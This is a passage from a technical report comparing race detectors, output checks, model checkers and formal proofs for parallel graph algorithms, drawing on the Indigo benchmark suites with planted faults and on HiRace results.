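The checker should therefore run as a separate process, load the graph from the original file, which the search must not be able to change, and receive nothing from the search except the distances. If the checker were part of the same C++ program, a data race in the search would make the checker's behaviour undefined too. After the check, users should take the distances from the checker's copy, because a faulty thread could still be changing the search's copy.

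Before subtracting distances, the checker should confirm that each one lies between 0 and *n* − 1 or is the marker for an unreached vertex. A corrupted distance could be any number, so subtracting two unchecked distances could overflow and cause undefined behaviour in the checker itself.

Checkers can have other bugs too. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes an optimiser for the teaching language Scratch that relies on a separate checker. The checker derives every fact it needs without relying on the optimiser, so mistakes in the optimiser should not lead it to accept a wrong program. But it has 9,921 lines of code, nearly twice as many as the untrusted part, and an audit found that it accepted some changes it should have rejected. The four conditions for breadth-first search fit in a few dozen lines, which a person can read closely or an agent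 can prove correct.

If a check fails, the system can run the search again or switch to a slow sequential version, so the user gets a correct answer late. A time limit can trigger the same response when a search hangs. Neither measure makes the search memory-safe, so if it handles untrusted files, an attacker may still be able to exploit an out-of-bounds write before the checker runs.

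## How the tools perform on parallel graph algorithms

Checking a program's output catches a wrong distance but not a write past the end of an array, so a reviewer still needs tools that find faults in the program itself. Measuring how many faults a tool finds in graph code requires programs with known faults. Martin Burtscher's group at Texas State University generates such programs for its Indigo suites, which contain thousands of versions of the same graph routines, some correct and some with deliberate mistakes.

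### How Indigo plants faults

*The Indigo Program-Verification Microbenchmark Suite of Irregular Parallel Code Patterns* (Liu, Azami and colleagues) reduces existing graph programs to six recurring patterns. In the *push* pattern, each vertex writes to its neighbours, as in breadth-first search. In the *pull* pattern, each vertex reads from its neighbours and writes only to itself. Another pattern adds vertices to a shared queue. *Path compression* shortens a chain of pointers while following it. The last two patterns update a shared value when a vertex or an edge meets a condition.

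The researchers wrote a few source files for each pattern and tagged the lines that could vary. A generator then picks one alternative for each tag. The example below, simplified from the suite, counts edges:

```c
for each neighbour v of u:
    if (u < v)
        atomic_add(&total, 1);    // faulty version: total++;
```

Other tags let an index run past the end of an array, remove a barrier, or put a non-atomic check before an atomic update. Programmers often add the same check to variant C as a shortcut. The generator produced 1,720 small programs for CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Of these, 952 are faulty, and each file's name lists its faults.

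### ThreadSanitizer and Archer on the small programs

The researchers ran 254 of the OpenMP programs on 209 graphs, using 2 threads and then 20. In the table, a "racy" program contains a data race, even if the race could not occur on the graph used.

| Tool | Threads | Runs of racy programs flagged | Runs of race-free programs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer | 2 | 53% | 22% | 64% |
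| ThreadSanitizer | 20 | 65% | 31% | 61% |
| Archer | 2 | 26% | 12% | 63% |
| Archer | 20 | 95% | 91% | 44% |

Archer flagged 95% of the programs with races, but with 20 threads it flagged almost every program, whether or not it had a race. If half of an agent's programs had a race, a warning from Archer would raise the probability that a given program had one from 50% to only about 51%.

Some of the missed races were impossible to observe. Of the 209 graphs, 75 have at most four vertices, and some of those have no edges. If no two threads reach the same data on such a graph, a happens-before detector has nothing to report.

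ThreadSanitizer's results also varied greatly between patterns. With 20 threads, it flagged 90% of the racy runs for path compression but only 40% for the shared queue. Its warnings about queues were almost always right, but fewer than half of its warnings about the push pattern were. A breadth-first search uses both the queue and push patterns, so a warning may be false and a clean run may have missed a race, and either result needs further checks.

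CIVL, a model checker for parallel C programs, reported no false errors but found faults in only 18 of 146 faulty OpenMP programs and 64 of 274 faulty GPU programs. It didn't support several atomic operations, and it stopped with an internal error on every OpenMP program that had a missing atomic operation. Liu and colleagues counted these failures as misses. The low figures therefore mainly measure how much of the language CIVL could handle in 2022, and are weak evidence about model checking as a method.

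NVIDIA's checker, then called Cuda-memcheck, also gave no false reports. It caught about two thirds of the races in shared memory, the only kind it checks for, and 60% of the out-of-bounds cases.

### Why regular loops are easier to test

DataRaceBench, a collection from 2017, consists mainly of regular OpenMP loops. In one of its programs, which Bora and colleagues discuss and which appears here in simplified form, several threads add the squares of a matrix's entries to the same ordinary variable:

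```c
#pragma omp parallel for
for (int row = 0; row < size; row++)
    for (int col = 0; col < size; col++)
        total += matrix[row][col] * matrix[row][col];    // all threads share total
```

The matrix program has a race whenever two threads each process a row, whatever numbers the matrix contains. In a graph program, two threads may race only if the vertices they process share a neighbour. One test can therefore expose the race in the matrix program, but a graph program may need to be tested on many different graphs.

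ThreadSanitizer detected 95% of the races in DataRaceBench's regular loops and 65% of those in Indigo's graph code with 20 threads. Archer detected 77.5% in DataRaceBench and 94.8% in Indigo with 20 threads, but only 26.1% in Indigo with two threads. Liu and colleagues compare the 77.5% with the two-thread figure and conclude that faults are harder to detect in irregular code. Archer's precision is better evidence for their conclusion, since it fell from 91% on the regular loops to 44% on the graph code with 20 threads. ThreadSanitizer's precision was slightly higher on the graph code than on the loops, possibly because the researchers had configured it to ignore everything outside the routine under test.

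### Complete graph algorithms

The small programs in the first suite don't compute anything useful. *Indigo3* (Liu, Azami and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to seven complete algorithms, including breadth-first search, shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. It combines 13 sets of programming styles with 15 types of fault to produce 41,790 programs, of which 2,516 are correct. The correct programs are reasonably realistic. The best OpenMP breadth-first search ran at 90% of the speed of an optimised version from another suite, though the shortest-path program reached only 10%.

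The tests used 67 graphs: all 64 undirected graphs on four labelled vertices, a road map of New York, a random graph, and a social network with 4.8 million vertices and 86 million edges. In the table, a flagged program is one for which the tool reported an error on at least one graph. Each faulty program has a single fault.

| Tool | Parallel faults flagged | Memory faults flagged | Correct programs flagged |
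|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer | 136 of 212 | 276 of 492 | 4 of 188 |
| Archer | 115 of 212 | 160 of 492 | 10 of 188 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 of 212 | 94 of 492 | 0 of 188 |
| iGUARD (GPU) | 219 of 544 | 245 of 1,250 | 36 of 774 |
| Compute Sanitizer (GPU) | 53 of 544 | 765 of 1,250 | 0 of 774 |

Compute Sanitizer is the successor to Cuda-memcheck. CIVL was too slow to include.

The parallel faults include livelocks, in which threads keep running without making progress, and race detectors aren't designed to find these. ThreadSanitizer caught 118 of the 158 other parallel faults, or 75%. If half of an agent's candidate programs had one of these other faults, about 21% of the programs that ThreadSanitizer passed on all 67 graphs would still be faulty.

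ThreadSanitizer flagged about 30% of runs of fault-free programs in the first suite but about 1% in Indigo3. Neither paper explains the drop. The two suites contain different programs, and the researchers switched compilers from GCC to Clang, which may have helped ThreadSanitizer follow OpenMP's barriers.

The remaining false alarms came from two common coding patterns: using OpenMP's built-in feature for adding up results from several threads, and swapping two array pointers between parallel loops. A level-by-level search often swaps its current and next queues this way, so a correct search could trigger a false alarm. Liu and colleagues confirmed that the alarms were false by rewriting the code without these patterns, which removed the warnings.

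### Memory faults inside a valid array

Race detectors are the wrong tools for most memory faults. The Indigo3 tests did not include AddressSanitizer, so its detection rate on these programs is unmeasured. It would probably catch many of the planted overflows, but it could not catch them all, as one type of fault shows.

Graph programs often store all the neighbour lists in one array, one after another. A second array records where each list starts:

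```text
neighbours:   1  2 | 0  2 | 0  1
starts:       0      2      4      6
```

Vertex 0 has neighbours 1 and 2, which are stored at positions 0 and 1 of the array. If the loop's condition uses `<=` instead of `<`, the program also reads position 2, where vertex 1's list begins. Position 2 is still inside the array, so AddressSanitizer reports no error. The extra read goes past the end of the array only for the last vertex's list.

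The mistake gives vertex 0 an edge that may not exist in the graph. In this triangle, the extra edge leads from vertex 0 back to itself, so a breadth-first search still returns the right distances. On another graph, the extra edge could create a false shortcut. Comparing the distances with those from a correct program would then reveal the fault.

### How the choice of graph and style affects detection

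Across all single and double faults tested, ThreadSanitizer flagged 67% of the faulty OpenMP programs on at least one graph but only 35% of the individual runs. A tester who used one graph picked at random would therefore catch about half as many faulty programs as one who used all 67.

Larger graphs raised ThreadSanitizer's detection rate for parallel faults only modestly, from 62% on graphs with at most three edges to 73%. This supports the argument that small cases expose most concurrency bugs, at least for planted faults. A test suite that takes little compute could include every four-vertex graph and a few large ones, but it could still miss faults that need more than four vertices, such as variant A's queue overflow.

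Programming style made a larger difference. ThreadSanitizer caught 71% of the faulty programs that divide their work by vertex but only 31% of those that divide it by edge. On GPUs, iGUARD caught 27% of the faulty programs whose queues exclude duplicates and 5% of those whose queues allow them. The groups contain different mixes of algorithms and faults, so style may not explain all of the difference. But an agent that reorganises a loop for speed may also change how likely a detector is to find mistakes in the code.

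### When output comparison did as well as a race detector

In *HiRace*, Jacobson, Burtscher and Gopalakrishnan present a race detector for GPUs and compare it with other methods on 580 Indigo programs, 346 of which contain a race. They ran each program on six graphs and also compared its output with that of a sequential version.

| Method | Races found on four graphs of 100–200 vertices | Races found on two graphs of 5 vertices |
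|---|---|---|
| HiRace | 1,384 of 1,384 | 477 of 692 |
| iGUARD | 1,191 of 1,384 | 266 of 692 |
| Output comparison | 1,190 of 1,384 | 238 of 692 |
| Compute Sanitizer | 368 of 1,384 | 184 of 692 |

On the larger graphs, comparing outputs found nearly the same number of races as iGUARD. This is strong evidence that output tests can catch many careless mistakes, such as an unprotected counter shared by hundreds of GPU threads.

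An optimising agent has usually already discarded the programs that fail the output tests, so the races that matter to a reviewer are the ones those tests miss. In 194 of the 1,384 cases, the program had a race but still returned the right output, and HiRace reported all 194. On one of the five-vertex graphs, output comparison found only 44 of the 346 races.

HiRace is also fast enough for large graphs. Over 11 graphs with up to 67 million edges, it slowed programs by an average factor of 7.5. In the 441 runs that allowed a comparison with iGUARD, iGUARD's average slowdown was more than 30 times and HiRace's was less than 3. HiRace is faster because it stores only a short summary of which groups of threads have accessed each memory location. This works well for programs that synchronise with barriers, but those that use locks need the older, more resource-intensive methods.

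Burtscher helped create both HiRace and the programs used to test it, so results on other groups' faulty code would be useful. Jacobson and colleagues also ran HiRace on six programs from elsewhere, but none was known to have a race. HiRace found an unplanned race in some of the Indigo programs, so the suite's labels were not fully reliable, and another tool's "false alarm" may occasionally have been correct.

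Static analysers for GPU code may report many races that can't occur. In the comparison by Nayak and colleagues, up to 79% of the reports from such tools were false. One of their examples copies the upper half of a matrix into the lower half. The copy is safe for square matrices, and the program checks that the matrix is square before starting the GPU routine. An analyser that reads only the GPU routine misses that check and warns of a race. A graph program could trigger the same kind of false warning if it checks its edges while loading the file and relies on that check later.

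### Races in some of the fastest published programs

Planted faults don't show how often experts leave races in real graph code. Liu, VanAusdal and Burtscher examined six graph programs in *Performance Impact of Removing Data Races from GPU Graph Analytics Programs*. All six were written by Burtscher's group and were among the fastest published for their problems, and five contained data races.

The exception computes shortest paths between all pairs of vertices. It works through a table in a fixed pattern, so each thread has its own entries. The other five programs follow edges, and their threads use ordinary reads and writes for shared vertex data such as labels or colours.

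To remove the races, the researchers replaced those accesses with atomic ones that use the weakest memory ordering. This was harder in the program for maximal independent sets, which stores each vertex's status in one byte. The atomic operations they used don't work on single bytes, so the new code treats four statuses as one word. It sets a status to zero like this:

```c
// words[] holds the statuses of four vertices per entry
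atomicAnd(&words[v / 4], ~(0xff << (8 * (v % 4))));
```

The mask leaves the other three statuses unchanged, and the hardware reads and writes the word in one step. An atomic read followed by a separate atomic write could lose another thread's update, as in variant B.

The table gives the range of average results on four generations of NVIDIA processors.

| Program | Effect of removing the races |
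|---|---|
| Maximal independent set | 5–11% faster |
| Graph colouring, minimum spanning tree | 0–8% slower |
| Connected components, strongly connected components | 1.1–2.2 times slower |

The connected-components program, which finds the separate pieces of a graph, repeatedly follows pointers to the vertex that represents each piece. With ordinary accesses, more of these reads could use the processor's fastest cache. The independent-set program repeatedly checks whether neighbouring vertices have changed. Liu and colleagues suggest it became faster because the compiler could no longer delay writes that other threads were waiting for.

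An agent that selects for speed would therefore tend to keep the race in the connected-components program and remove the one in the independent-set program. The effect of a repair on speed also depends on the input. On one GPU, the repaired connected-components program ran at 47% of the original speed on the New York road map but at 99% on a map of Europe. Repairs generally reduced speed more on newer GPUs than on older ones, so the incentive to leave races in place may grow.

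The researchers looked for races with iGUARD and Compute Sanitizer and by reading the code themselves. Both tools miss many races, so the evidence that the repaired programs are race-free comes largely from that reading. The programs show that experienced programmers publish code with races, but six programs from one group are too small a sample to establish how common such races are elsewhere.

### Proofs of parallel graph algorithms

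Researchers have proved several parallel graph algorithms correct. In 2015, Ilya Sergey, Aleksandar Nanevski and Anindya Banerjee published a machine-checked proof for a program that builds a spanning tree, a set of edges that connects every vertex without forming a cycle. Each vertex has at most two outgoing edges. A thread claims a vertex with a compare-and-swap, explores both edges in parallel, and deletes any edge that leads to a vertex already claimed. The proof shows that the remaining edges form a spanning tree, provided that every vertex is reachable from the start and no other code changes the graph.

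This goes further than the earlier proof for variant C, which does not prove the distances correct. The spanning tree also required a proof that the parts built by different threads fit together as one tree.

Oortwijn, Huisman and colleagues applied VerCors, a verifier based on separation logic, to parallel nested depth-first search. Model checkers use this algorithm to look for a reachable cycle through a marked state, since such a cycle can represent an infinite run that violates the specification. One search looks for marked states, and a second looks for a path from each marked state back to itself. In the parallel version, several threads search the same graph and share some of their results.

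The proof also made it easier to verify changes to the algorithm. The accompanying code, *Artifact for Automated Verification of Parallel Nested DFS, TACAS’20*, includes the original and two optimised versions. An agent that optimises code could benefit too, because much of an existing proof may still apply after a small change, as it did for xv6.

Researchers have also used VerCors to prove that a GPU version of the Bellman–Ford algorithm returns correct results. Bellman–Ford finds shortest paths in a graph whose edges have lengths. In each round, the threads test whether any edge gives a shorter route to the vertex at its end. The main difficulty in the proof was finding suitable invariants. The mathematical argument can use one like this:

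```text
After round k, for every vertex v:
    true distance  ≤  dist[v]  ≤  shortest length using at most k edges
```

The left side holds because every finite value in `dist` is the length of a real route. For the right side, the shortest route to `v` with at most *k* + 1 edges ends with an edge from some vertex `u`. After round *k*, `dist[u]` is at most the length of the route up to `u`. In the next round, some thread tests the edge from `u` to `v`, so `dist[v]` becomes at most the length of the whole route.

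In a graph of *n* vertices with no cycles of negative length, a shortest route needs at most *n* − 1 edges. After *n* − 1 rounds, both sides of the invariant therefore equal the true distance.

The order of the threads doesn't matter. If one thread has already lowered `dist[u]` during the current round, another may find a shorter route to `v`, and the invariant still holds. But the update must be an atomic minimum. Otherwise, two threads could both read 9 from `dist[v]`, one could write 5, and the other could then replace the 5 with 7.

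Connected-components programs often use union-find, a data structure that records which vertices belong to the same group. In 2024, Prasad Jayanti and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that each operation in a concurrent version appears to take effect at a single moment, even when many threads use it at once. The proof covers a mathematical description of the algorithm, so a C++ implementation could still contain a data race or a memory error. Other proofs do not cover parallel execution. For example, one in the proof assistant Isabelle covers a sequential algorithm for strongly connected components, although the algorithm's designer also created a parallel version.

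Agents have verified harder code than variant C's claim on a vertex, including the locks and file system in xv6. They may therefore be able to verify a short parallel search, but the xv6, VeruSAGE and Iris results don't test this directly. A program such as VieCut would take much more work, because its proof would have to cover the heuristic, both contraction methods and the rules for switching between them.

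### What "large" means for each kind of tool

Graph size matters most for tools that check a program as it runs. ThreadSanitizer handled a graph with 86 million edges in the Indigo3 tests, but it needs too much extra memory to check a graph that nearly fills the machine's memory.

Tools that explore schedules are limited mainly by the number of threads and steps. CIVL used only two threads in the OpenMP tests and was still too slow for the complete algorithms in Indigo3.

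A proof that covers all graphs stays the same length however large the input graph is. Its difficulty depends on the length of the code and how subtle the reasons are for why the code is correct. The proof must include any limits in the program, such as the largest number of edges a 32-bit index can represent.

The table summarises these limits. "Unmeasured" means the studies discussed here give no figure for parallel graph code. Few of the studies recorded working time, so the last column mostly lists what a person has to do.

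| Tool family | What a pass covers | Memory safety | Data races | Right answers | Largest graph or code | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output tests | The runs made | Only if the output changes or the program crashes | Only if the output changes | Yes, on those runs | About 10 million vertices (Yang and colleagues) | Supply correct answers |
| AddressSanitizer | The runs made | Most out-of-bounds accesses and uses after free | No | No | Unmeasured | Rebuild and run tests |
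| Race detectors | The runs made | A few errors, indirectly | Many, but not all | No | 86 million edges on a CPU (Liu and colleagues); 67 million on a GPU (Jacobson and colleagues) | Rebuild, run tests and judge reports |
| Random schedulers | The schedules tried | Only with a check for errors | Usually need a separate detector | Only with a check of the answer | Unmeasured | Write small tests |
| Model checkers | All runs within set limits | If the tool checks it | If the tool checks them | If the test states what is right | Small OpenMP patterns with 2 threads (Liu and colleagues) | Write small tests and set limits |
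| Safe Rust | All runs | Yes, if libraries and compiler are correct | Yes, on the same condition | No | 14 benchmark programs, all with some irregular accesses (Abdi and colleagues) | Port the code and add atomics or checks |
| Sound race analysers | All runs | No, needs a separate analysis | Yes, if the program passes | No | Graph code unmeasured; 2 of 18 real C programs passed (Holter and colleagues) | Judge warnings |
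| Proofs in separation logic | All runs in the model | Yes | Yes, on ordinary memory | Yes, if the specification says so | Nested depth-first search (Oortwijn and colleagues); a 6,657-line kernel (Kaashoek and Zeldovich) | Write the specification and guide the proof; 102 days for the kernel |
| Equivalence proofs for GPU kernels | All runs with the stated sizes | May need a separate check | Yes | As right as the old program | No graph searches; machine-learning kernels only | Choose a trusted old program |
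| Answer checking | The answer checked | No | No | Yes, for that answer | Unmeasured; time grows linearly for breadth-first search | Write and verify a short checker |
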